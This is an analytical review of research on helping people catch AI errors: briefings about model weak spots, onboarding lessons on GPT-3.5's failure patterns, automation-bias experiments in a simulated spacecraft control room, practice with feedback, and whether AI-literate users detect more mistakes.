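Unlike a general warning, a briefing tells users which kinds of task to distrust the model on. If those tasks are easy to recognise, users can check the risky answers closely and accept most of the rest. Some briefings have helped, but the most detailed experiments measured people's final accuracy or their predictions rather than how many wrong outputs they accepted.

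### Short texts

Models usually do worse on data unlike their training data. For example, a model trained on daylight photographs may misread photographs taken at night. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, gave people a short text warning them about this drop in performance, and it significantly reduced over-reliance. The text was more specific than a general warning because it told people which kind of data to be careful with. But the weakness it described is common to most models, and readers still had to recognise unfamiliar data themselves.

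Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a text on AI literacy that took about five minutes to read reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The Estonian students, by contrast, rejected more right answers after reading a text of about the same length, but their experiment was small, so chance could explain some of the difference. Testing a general text can't show whether people benefit from learning a particular model's weak spots.

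### Descriptions beside the AI's answers

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested more specific information with 225 people recruited online. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, labelled satellite images, or identified birds. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to work alone, 25 to work with a simulated AI, and 25 to work with the same AI plus descriptions of where it failed.

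Each person saw 30 items. The AI was wrong on one of 20 ordinary items, three of five items in one weak category, and four of five in another. For the hotel reviews, the weak categories were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. Each item in a weak category appeared with a description, for example that the model was 20% accurate for items of this type. Both groups with the AI had read that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw.

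People with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. These gains combine the effects of the AI and the descriptions. The descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task compared with the AI alone. On the satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and neither kind of help made a significant difference.

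The descriptions clearly helped with woodpeckers, one of the AI's weak categories. People who had the AI but no descriptions did worse on these birds than people without the AI, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage. Participants could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart, but many followed the AI's wrong answer unless they knew that the AI often confused these birds. This is good evidence that specific information about an AI's failures can help people reject its wrong outputs.

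The descriptions made no significant difference in the categories of hotel reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. But each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was right only 20% of the time, anyone who always chose the opposite answer would have scored 80%. People may need to be told how to use information about a model's weaknesses, even when the right response looks obvious.

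The researchers also conclude that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items. This is plausible, because people may feel safer using a model once they know where it makes errors. However, the significant differences reported for ordinary items are between people with the AI and people without it, so they don't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

Like the physicians' traffic light, these descriptions appeared at the moment of decision, so people didn't have to remember them or work out which items they applied to. The simulated AI's weak categories were also easy to define and had very high error rates, while a real model's weaknesses may be less clear-cut.

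### Turning a model's errors into lessons

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people about real models before the test. In earlier work, Mozannar and other colleagues had asked people to study examples and describe the AI's weak areas themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest. The 2023 team therefore developed a method that finds and describes these areas automatically.

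The method starts with data on how people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI. It converts each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items have similar numbers. Items then become points in a space, and an algorithm searches for regions where people would benefit most from changing their habits. For each region, it compares two rules, "use the AI's answer" and "ignore the AI", and calculates:

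gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the rule

A region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same rule must suit most of its items. Because the algorithm searches for any harmful habit, it finds regions where people trust the AI too little as well as too much. One region in the exam experiment consisted of marketing questions, on which the AI was 92% accurate and people were 40% accurate. People were taught to rely on the AI for those questions, so this teaching covers more than a briefing on failure patterns would.

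Next, a language model describes each region in words, based on 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside it. The algorithm then looks for two counterexamples: an item outside the region that fits the description well and an item inside the region that fits it badly. The language model uses these to revise the description. In one case, the region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars. After two rounds of revision, the description specified an uncongested highway.

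People then take a lesson on each region. They judge an example with the AI's answer available, then learn whether they and the AI were right. They see the region's description, the recommended rule and more examples, and later repeat any lesson they got wrong. The teaching therefore combines a briefing with practice and feedback. Afterward, people take a test on new items with the AI's help.

### Better results on images than on exam questions

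In one experiment, people judged whether blurred photographs taken from a car showed a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. Each condition had 50 people, who each judged 20 photographs. In another experiment, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The questions came mostly from 14 subjects in MMLU, a standard test for language models.

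| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic lights, people who took the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than those who did not (*p* = .042 after correcting for multiple comparisons, with a rough 95% interval of about 2 to 9 points). They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 7.8. On the exam questions, the lessons had no measurable effect, with an interval from about 5 points worse to 4 points better.

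The gain on traffic lights doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more of the AI's errors. Some of it may have come from accepting more right answers, since those who took the lessons used the AI's answer for 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for those who did not. The reported results don't give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

It is also doubtful that the descriptions caused the gain. One described "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit almost any photograph taken from a car. People may have learned more from judging blurred photographs and getting feedback. Another group practiced with feedback but no descriptions, using examples selected by a different algorithm, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this group did not score significantly higher than the untaught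 group, and take this as a sign that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the benefit of the full lessons. But the group with full lessons scored only 2.2 points higher than the practice group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The exam experiment doesn't test whether a briefing helps, because even the group that got no lessons received one. Everyone read a card listing GPT-3.5's accuracy on different kinds of question, including 43% for machine learning, 44% for moral scenarios, 85% for management and marketing, and 86% for psychology and sociology. The experiment therefore compared the card alone with the card plus lessons, and its results give little reason to add the lessons.

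The lessons may also have added less because some of GPT-3.5's explanations already gave people a reason to be careful, by stating that the question could not be answered from the information given. And because people working alone answered only about half of the questions correctly, those who rejected a wrong answer would often have replaced it with another wrong one.

Among people who had GPT-3.5's help on the exam questions, those who saw recommendations to use or ignore its answers but had taken no lessons were the least accurate. They scored about 5 points lower than people who had neither recommendations nor lessons. The difference could be due to chance (corrected *p* = .10), but they also took about six seconds longer per question, so there is no sign that the recommendations helped. The recommendations depended on the region a question belonged to, whereas the physicians' traffic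 light came from models that had rated the particular answer. People told to ignore the AI on a whole region will sometimes discard a right answer that they may not be able to find alone.

### Coverage and error ratio

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated three possible explanations for why the lessons had failed on exam questions: GPT-3.5's errors might not form teachable patterns, the automatic method might describe the patterns badly, or accuracy might be the wrong measure of success.

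To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two quantities. For a group of tasks *G*:

coverage = wrong answers in *G* / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in *G* / right answers in *G*

Coverage is the share of the model's total error that the pattern accounts for. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers for each right one within the group, so it shows how unreliable the model is there. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three.

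Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Three possible patterns might look like this:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mathematics | 150 | 350 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Fractions | 30 | 60 | 15% | 0.50 |
| Fractions in problems about fuel | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.00 |

"All mathematics" covers most of the errors, but the model answers too many mathematics questions correctly for the pattern to meet the cut-off. The pattern about fuel is a very strong sign of an error, but it would rarely be useful. "Fractions" just meets the cut-off and covers enough errors that a user might reasonably learn it.

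Even so, she can't tell from the fractions pattern which answers are wrong. If she used to accept every answer and now stops using the model for fractions, she avoids 30 wrong answers and gives up 60 right ones. Her over-reliance rate falls from 100% to 85%, and her under-reliance rate rises from zero to 7.5%. A model with an error ratio of *r* is right on 1/(1 + *r*) of the tasks in the group. Here that is two-thirds, so avoiding the model makes her more accurate only if she can solve more than two-thirds of the fraction problems herself.

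She would do better to use the briefing to decide which answers to check. One in three fraction answers is wrong, compared with about 19% of the others (170 of 910). She would find errors at nearly twice the rate by checking the fraction answers, provided she can recognise the errors. But if she checked only those answers, she would miss 85% of the model's errors.

### Were the descriptions to blame?

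Stringham and colleagues found patterns that met the cut-off, so a lack of patterns can't easily explain why the lessons failed. In the mathematics part of MMLU, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in all five subjects, which accounted for all the mathematical errors. A user could learn a single rule not to rely on GPT-3.5 for these kinds of mathematics. In the health part, two subjects met the cut-off and accounted for 36.7% of the errors.

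The researchers then tested how well four automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns. Another language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched the true patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. One method was to give GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the material. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25. For abstract algebra, for example, it produced a description of complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would give a user little idea which questions to doubt.

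Stringham and colleagues suggest that inaccurate descriptions may explain why the lessons didn't help with exam questions. This is doubtful, because the descriptions people received in that experiment were easy to understand. They included "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience" and questions about global statistics and trends. The descriptions in the traffic-light experiment were much vaguer, yet the lessons there appeared to work. Mozannar and colleagues had given their algorithm the subject of each exam question, which probably made its descriptions clearer.

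The ratings are still a concern for producing briefings automatically. Real tasks usually lack labels as convenient as exam subjects, and a description that misses the key feature could lead users to check answers that don't need checking.

### Predicting where GPT-3.5 would fail

Stringham and colleagues tested their third explanation in a study with 20 people. Participants read 20 exam questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each one or were uncertain. They did not have to answer the questions or judge GPT-3.5's replies. They then learned the descriptions from the earlier exam experiment, practised applying them with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again.

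Of the 20 participants, 18 scored higher after the lesson. The improvement was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .0009) and large by the usual conventions (*d* = 0.88). Judging by the *p*-value, this *d* compares the average gain with the spread of individual gains, so it isn't comparable with the *d* for the Estonian students. Participants with a graduate-level background in computer science improved by an average of 11 percentage points, and the others by 20.

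The averages hide large differences between topics. Scores improved in nine of the 14 subjects, fell in four and stayed the same in one.

| Type of question | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fitted no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

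Participants' predictions that GPT-3.5 would fail on moral scenarios fell from 16 before the lesson to three after it. No description mentioned this topic. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people matched it to the description of sociology questions, for which the lesson had recommended relying on the AI. GPT-3.5 was only 44% accurate on moral scenarios, according to the card in the earlier experiment, so the lesson seems to have made people more willing to use the AI for questions it usually got wrong. A briefing can encourage over-reliance if people apply reassuring advice too broadly.

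The study had no control group, so the lesson may not have caused all of the improvement. People had already thought about each question and written down their reasons, and some might have changed their minds on a second reading even without the lesson. The researchers also recruited doctoral students in their own field and their friends, after finding that most people in an online pilot had misunderstood the task or made little effort. These participants may have tried harder than ordinary users and wanted the study to succeed.

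A more serious doubt is that the scoring may exaggerate how much people learned about predicting GPT-3.5's errors. According to the paper, the test evaluated whether people selected the correct options "based on the onboarding", which seems to mean the options that followed from the lesson. For the five questions that fitted no description, the correct response was apparently "uncertain". Nobody chose it before the lesson, but afterwards 63% of responses to these questions were correct. If these questions counted for a quarter of the total, they alone would have added about 16 points to the average score. That could be most of the improvement, and it would largely reflect people learning when the lesson didn't apply.

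### Failure prediction or team accuracy?

Stringham and colleagues argue that how well users predict the AI's failures is a better measure of such teaching than team accuracy, the accuracy of users' final answers when they have the AI's help. They have good reason, since a user who correctly suspects GPT-3.5's answer to an anatomy question may still answer wrongly if she knows no anatomy.

Stringham and colleagues' stronger claim is that the choice of measure alone can change the conclusion about whether teaching works. Their study doesn't establish this, because it also differed from the earlier one in other ways. Mozannar and colleagues compared people who took the lessons with people who had read only the card, while Stringham and colleagues compared the same people before and after the lessons. They also recruited different kinds of participants and did not measure team accuracy. To isolate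 the effect of the measure, they would have had to randomly assign people to take the lessons or not, and then record both predictions and final answers.

A briefing can also make users' predictions less accurate when a pattern only just meets the 0.5 cut-off. In the fractions example, the model is right on 60 of 90 problems. If researchers score predictions against the model's actual answers, a user who follows the briefing and predicts failure on every fraction problem will be right 30 times, while one who ignores it and always predicts success will be right 60 times. Predicting failure is more accurate only when the error ratio exceeds 1. Below that, a briefing can still give users good reason to check an answer, even though the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

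More importantly, predicting that a model will fail is different from detecting an error in its answer. People in the study decided whether to use GPT-3.5 based on the question, before seeing an answer, as the Australian participants did when they rated which health questions they would ask ChatGPT. Someone who knows that a model is unreliable on global statistics may still accept a precise, confidently stated figure, and a user who expected a good answer can still notice that the one they got makes no sense.

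For a more direct test, researchers could show taught and untaught people the same mix of right and wrong outputs, some from the groups the briefing covers and some from outside them. If the briefing works as intended, taught people will accept fewer wrong answers within those groups without rejecting many more right ones. Their responses to the other outputs would show whether they applied the advice too broadly, as people seem to have done with moral scenarios. Researchers could still report team accuracy, since employers and patients care about the final answer, but a briefing could pass this test without improving team accuracy.

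### What happens when the model changes

Cabrera and colleagues see descriptions of a model's behaviour as an intermediate solution while developers work on improvements. They argue that even known failures are hard to fix in modern models, because correcting one weakness can introduce others and the necessary training data may be expensive. This is reasonable, but a briefing becomes out of date when developers fix the failures it describes.

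Stringham and colleagues' results show how quickly this can happen. They examined 4,900 school mathematics problems from the MathCAMPS dataset, grouped by skill. Five patterns met the 0.5 cut-off for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, but only one did for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. At least four of the five patterns that a GPT-3.5 user might have learned would therefore no longer meet the cut-off for GPT-4o. These counts exclude one skill with 0% accuracy, which the researchers treated as an outlier. Unless something was wrong with the problems or the marking, that skill would have been the most useful one to teach.

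An outdated briefing can do harm. Suppose a new version of the model in the worked example gets only four of the 90 fraction problems wrong. A user who still refuses to use it for fractions now gives up 86 right answers to avoid four wrong ones. The briefing has led her to under-rely on the model, and she may not notice the improvement because she never uses the model for fractions. She may also miss new weaknesses if she assumes the model is reliable on any topic her old briefing doesn't mention.

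Patterns also differ between models available at the same time. On the same mathematics problems, Claude 3 Opus had four patterns that met the cut-off, while Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku each had seven. An employee who uses more than one chatbot might need a separate briefing for each. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers could issue new descriptions with each update. Reliable automatic methods would make that easier, but users would still have to learn the new descriptions and forget the old ones.

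All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old, so their particular failure patterns are little help to people deciding when to trust a current chatbot. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also doesn't show that every new model will have fewer teachable patterns. People may ask a better model harder questions, and its errors on those could form new patterns.

If models become more accurate on a set of tasks, fewer groups will have error ratios as high as 0.5. Stringham and colleagues note that lower cut-offs may be appropriate for highly accurate models, or in fields such as medicine where errors do more harm. But a lower cut-off makes a briefing harder to act on. At an error ratio of 0.05, there is one wrong answer for every 20 right ones, so a user who follows the briefing has to check about 21 answers for each error she could catch. How many errors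 she catches may depend more on whether she keeps checking after the first dozen answers turn out to be right than on how well she understood the briefing.

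## Practice on AI mistakes with feedback

Practice with feedback lets people discover an AI's errors instead of just being told where it fails. The best evidence that this helps comes from experiments with a simulated control room, done long before ChatGPT. People who had seen an automated aid fail were less likely to be caught by the same kind of failure again. In one experiment, however, this experience did not protect them against a different kind of failure.

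### What feedback can teach

Practice can teach people how often the AI is wrong and which outputs are most likely to be wrong. The error rate alone is not much help. A user who knows only that a model is wrong half the time, and so rejects half of its outputs at random, will on average catch half the errors and discard half the right answers.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. It is simplest in terms of odds, the number of wrong outputs for each right one:

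odds after seeing a warning sign = odds before × (share of wrong outputs with the sign / share of right outputs with the sign)

Suppose one in 11 AI-written summaries contains an error, so right summaries outnumber wrong ones ten to one. Suppose also that half of the wrong summaries include a quotation without a page number, but only 5% of the right ones do. Such quotations are ten times as common among wrong summaries, which offsets the ten-to-one ratio, so a summary with one is as likely to be wrong as right.

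Practice can help users estimate how often the AI makes mistakes and how well a warning sign predicts one, but only if they find out which outputs were wrong. Someone who accepts an invented source and never learns that it was invented will count it as a correct output. People may therefore use a chatbot for years without learning much about the errors they miss.

### Failures in a simulated control room

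Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's life-support system. When a part failed, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. Before ordering a repair, students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had two smaller tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. They had already learned to diagnose faults by hand, so they knew enough to catch the aid's errors.

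In one of these experiments, published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, trainees who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly.

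In related work from 2006, the group had noticed that trainees who saw the aid make wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. They seemed to have learned to distrust the aid's diagnoses while still trusting it to raise an alarm when something was wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the reverse case in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008).

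The analysis covers 23 students. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During one group's training, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. Students recorded every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. The other group trained with an aid that made no mistakes. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and later misdiagnosed a third.

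| | Saw missed alarms in training | Only told that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

The effect on the first missed fault is very large and hard to attribute to chance, even though the percentages seem to represent only 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10. Both groups had received the general warning, so the result also directly compares the warning plus practice with the warning alone.

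The advantage had nearly disappeared by the second missed fault, apparently because students who had only been told about failures learned from the first one they experienced. The main benefit of training was that the first failure happened in a practice session, where it did no harm. This benefit would matter more for chatbot users, who may not learn from the chatbot's first failure at work because nobody tells them about it.

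### Missed alarms and wrong advice

In the same experiment, training on missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The groups also did not differ in how thoroughly they had checked earlier diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues see this as partly good news, because students did not lose faith in the whole system when one part failed. That would have led them to doubt sound advice, as the Estonian students seem to have done. But the finding also means that training has to cover every function of the aid and the ways each can fail. This is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and diagnoses faults, but harder for a chatbot, which can summarise, calculate, translate and cite. A user who has practised on its arithmetic may be no more careful with its citations. It is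 uncertain whether people divide a chatbot's abilities this way, since all its answers appear in the same window and in the same confident prose.

Practice on wrong diagnoses does not fully explain the low figure of 21% in the earlier experiment. If the trained and untrained groups were equal in size, at most about 42% of the untrained students there followed the wrong diagnosis, well below the 74% in the later experiment, so something besides the training must have differed between the two experiments.

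Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a better test in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They randomly assigned 88 students, all warned to check every diagnosis, to four groups. The aid gave only two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In all four groups, it then made 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
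|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure cut over-reliance from about 20% to 5%. Only 11 people made the error, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 2 to 29 percentage points. Reichenbach and colleagues report *p* < .03, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives *p* = .049.

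They did not report how often each group rejected correct diagnoses, so the early failure could also have increased under-reliance. This seems less of a worry than with the maths puzzles, because students could resolve their doubts by checking the readings. Among students who then received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer to decide.

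### Looking without seeing

People who check more do not always detect more errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other five had opened every one. When the researchers asked these five afterwards what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the display they had opened showed it was much too low.

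Reichenbach and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings.

Training can therefore get people to check sources again without getting them to read carefully enough to catch errors. An employee who opens every link in an AI-written report may still miss that one of the pages doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Asking her to summarize each source in writing before she reads the AI's claim might help more than asking her to open the link, although the Berlin experiments did not test this.

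The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training in general. It concludes that complacency, the failure to monitor automation properly, "cannot be overcome with simple practice", and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are compatible with this if prevention means eliminating the problem, since some trained students still followed wrong advice, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that training makes no difference. Much may depend on what "simple practice" involves, since hours of practice with an aid that never fails would mostly teach people that they don't need to check.

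### Choosing examples to learn from

The control-room aid had few functions, so researchers could simply stage a failure of each. Where a model's errors are scattered over thousands of possible questions, somebody has to choose which ones people practise on. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for doing this. (A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, and deferring to it means using its answer.)

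Their method starts with an assumption about how people learn from practice. When someone meets a new question, she recalls the practice questions that resemble it, and each of these votes for relying on the AI or on herself. Closer matches count for more:

weight for relying on the AI = total similarity of recalled examples where the AI was the better choice / total similarity of all recalled examples

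If the new question has a similarity of 0.9 to one where she should have trusted herself, and 0.6 to one where she should have relied on the AI, the weight for relying on the AI is 0.6/1.5, or 40%, so she answers the question herself. If nothing she practised on is similar enough, she does what she did before the training. This would explain why practising on missed alarms did not help with wrong diagnoses.

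If she applies an example too narrowly, she learns only that the AI got one question wrong. She can also apply it too widely, as people seem to have done after the briefing on GPT-3.5, when they used advice about sociology on moral scenarios. The algorithm therefore pairs each example with a surrounding region of similar questions. At every step it adds the example and region that would most reduce the errors the person and the AI make together. The researchers can also require that most questions in a region call for the same choice.

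In their main experiment, online workers answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. During training, they answered each selected question, learned how they and the AI had done, and saw what characterised similar questions. They then wrote themselves a lesson on whether to trust the AI in such cases. Only about half described the AI's weak areas accurately, so the 2023 team automated the descriptions for its lessons on traffic lights and exam questions.

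That half did better on the test than the rest, but this is weak evidence that the lesson caused the higher scores. The researchers did not randomly assign people to understand the examples, and the more attentive workers would probably have done better anyway. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that provides more direct support. In that experiment, seven handpicked examples made online workers better at detecting the AI's failures on questions about images.

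### Learning the AI or learning the task

Mozannar and colleagues assume that training changes when people use the AI but not how well they do the task alone. Other training aims to improve how well people do the task itself. In 2020, Lai, Liu and Tan designed tutorials on deceptive reviews, and Stringham and colleagues count these tutorials among the ways of preparing people to work with AI. Someone who gets better at recognising deceptive reviews can catch more of an AI's wrong verdicts, but would also do better without an AI.

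Testing people both with and without the AI helps to distinguish learning the task from learning about the AI. If training raises scores equally with and without the AI's help, people have probably learned the task, and any improvement in judging when the AI is wrong may come only from that new skill. If scores rise only with the AI's help, people have probably learned something about the AI, though they may have learned to accept its right answers without learning to reject its wrong ones.

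The difference between learning to recognise deceptive reviews and learning one model's habits matters most when the AI changes, because only the first should remain useful with a different model.

### Seeing more errors and using the AI less

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 577 adults in the United States still wanted to use an AI tool after watching it make mistakes. Participants saw the tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written prompts. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed, earning ten cents for each correct prediction. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

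Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and they used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. Under these rules, someone indifferent to risk does best by bidding the reward multiplied by her expected chance of success.

| Failures seen, of 10 | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
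|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the bids. People learned cautiously from the failures. Between the first and last rows, the tool's record worsened by 40 percentage points, but the implied chance of success fell by only 12 points. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because ten attempts are not much evidence, and participants now had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability. They had also seen a summary of the tool's results before bidding, so we can't tell from the bids what they would have learned from the attempts alone.

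Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy things is harder to predict. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .161). But the interval around that difference extends to about three cents, roughly the effect of seeing two more failures, so the experiment did not show that people are indifferent to where an AI fails. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

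Like the predictions about GPT-3.5, these bids don't measure error detection, because participants made them before the tool had drawn anything. Someone who bids low may still overlook a missing arrow in a finished diagram.

The average bid is a poor measure of whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who has learned that the tool fails only on complex diagrams should bid more for simple diagrams and less for complex ones, so her average might match that of someone who noticed only the overall error rate.

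### When errors are rare

The tool in this experiment failed at least once in every ten attempts. Many AI systems that people use at work err much less often, which makes their mistakes difficult to practise on. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a set of 50 practice items contains no errors is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of trainees would see only correct outputs. Another 37% would see exactly one error, and 26% would see two or more. A trainee would need 149 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and about 500 to see ten. At a minute per item, 500 items would take more than eight hours.

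The problem is worse if errors come in several kinds and people learn to detect each kind separately, as the control-room results suggest. With four equally common kinds, each would appear in 0.5% of outputs, and 78% of trainees would not see a given kind in 50 items. Trainees who saw no errors might trust the AI more than before.

Trainers therefore have to add errors to the practice set. This lets people compare many wrong outputs with right ones, but it also gives them a false idea of how common errors are. Take the quotation without a page number, which is ten times as common among wrong summaries as among right ones. In a practice set where half the summaries are wrong, 91% of those with the sign contain an error. At work, where 2% are wrong, only 17% do:

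| | Wrong summaries with the sign | Right summaries with the sign | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice: 100 wrong, 100 right | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Work: 20 wrong, 980 right | 10 | 49 | 17% |

A user who has learned to reject any summary with this sign will discard about five good summaries for each bad one. She under-relies on the AI even though she has learned a real difference between right and wrong outputs. False alarms do much less harm if she has learned to check such summaries instead. She finds ten errors in 59 checks, while checking summaries at random would take about 500.

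Telling people the true error rate at the end of practice may not be enough. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust in a model, but the effect faded quickly once they had seen the model at work. People who have just practised on many errors may likewise believe what they saw over what they were told. Trainers could instead follow the enriched set with a longer set at the true error rate, so that people learn to recognise errors from the first and how often to expect them from the second. However, a long run of correct outputs could undo the caution they have just acquired.

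### How long the lesson lasts

In the control-room experiments, students who had seen an early failure trusted the aid less, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking remained nearly complete even as their trust recovered, until the final failure about two hours later. People's reported trust may therefore be a poor guide to whether a lesson has lasted.

But 20 correct outputs is a short run. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a user has about a 67% chance of seeing no errors in 20 outputs, and will see an average of 49 correct outputs before each error. The Berlin students also knew they were in an experiment on a system that might fail, so they had much more reason to keep looking for mistakes than an office worker who hasn't noticed one in three months.

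Reichenbach and colleagues tested students in the same session as the failure, and the training on missed alarms also took place on the day of the test. These experiments can't show whether people would still check more carefully a week later. In the exam-question study by Stringham and colleagues, people saw the same questions before and after a lesson about a language model, so the study can't show how far the lesson transfers to new questions.

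A stronger test would randomly assign people to practise on a chatbot's errors, to read about them, or to do neither. Several weeks later, everyone would judge new outputs, some with the kinds of errors used in the practice and some with other kinds. Including outputs from a newer model would show whether anything people had learned still helped after an update.

Researchers would then face the rare-error problem again. At a 2% error rate, each person would see an average of one wrong output in 50, so the study would need very many participants to measure over-reliance precisely. Adding errors to the test would reduce the number of participants needed, but people who notice several mistakes in the first few minutes may become more vigilant than they would be at work.

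## Whether people who know more about AI catch more of its errors

Researchers can also compare people who already know a lot about AI with people who know little. In several such studies, people who knew more accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but in some they also accepted less of its correct advice. In another study, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their own performance slightly more than others did.

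### Why a comparison can mislead

None of these studies can show whether knowing more about AI causes people to catch more of its errors, because the researchers couldn't assign that knowledge at random. People who know more about AI may also be better educated, use it more often, or have more confidence in their own judgement.

Suppose that graduates catch 60% of an AI's errors and everyone else catches 40%, regardless of how much anyone in either group knows about AI. Suppose also that 80% of AI-literate people are graduates, compared with 40% of other people. AI-literate people would then catch 56% of errors on average (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40), and other people would catch 48%. A survey would find that AI-literate people catch more errors, even though teaching someone about AI would make no difference.

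Researchers can adjust for education if they have recorded it, but not for traits they haven't measured, such as carefulness. Catching errors can also lead people to learn more about AI. For example, someone who catches a chatbot inventing a source may then read about why chatbots do this.

### Logic questions with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged their own performance on 20 logic questions from the LSAT. Participants with AI help had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one prompt for each question. Afterwards they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

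Participants then completed SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire on which people rate their own AI literacy. It covers technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The second study added a group without AI, and the researchers promised both groups a bonus for accurate estimates.

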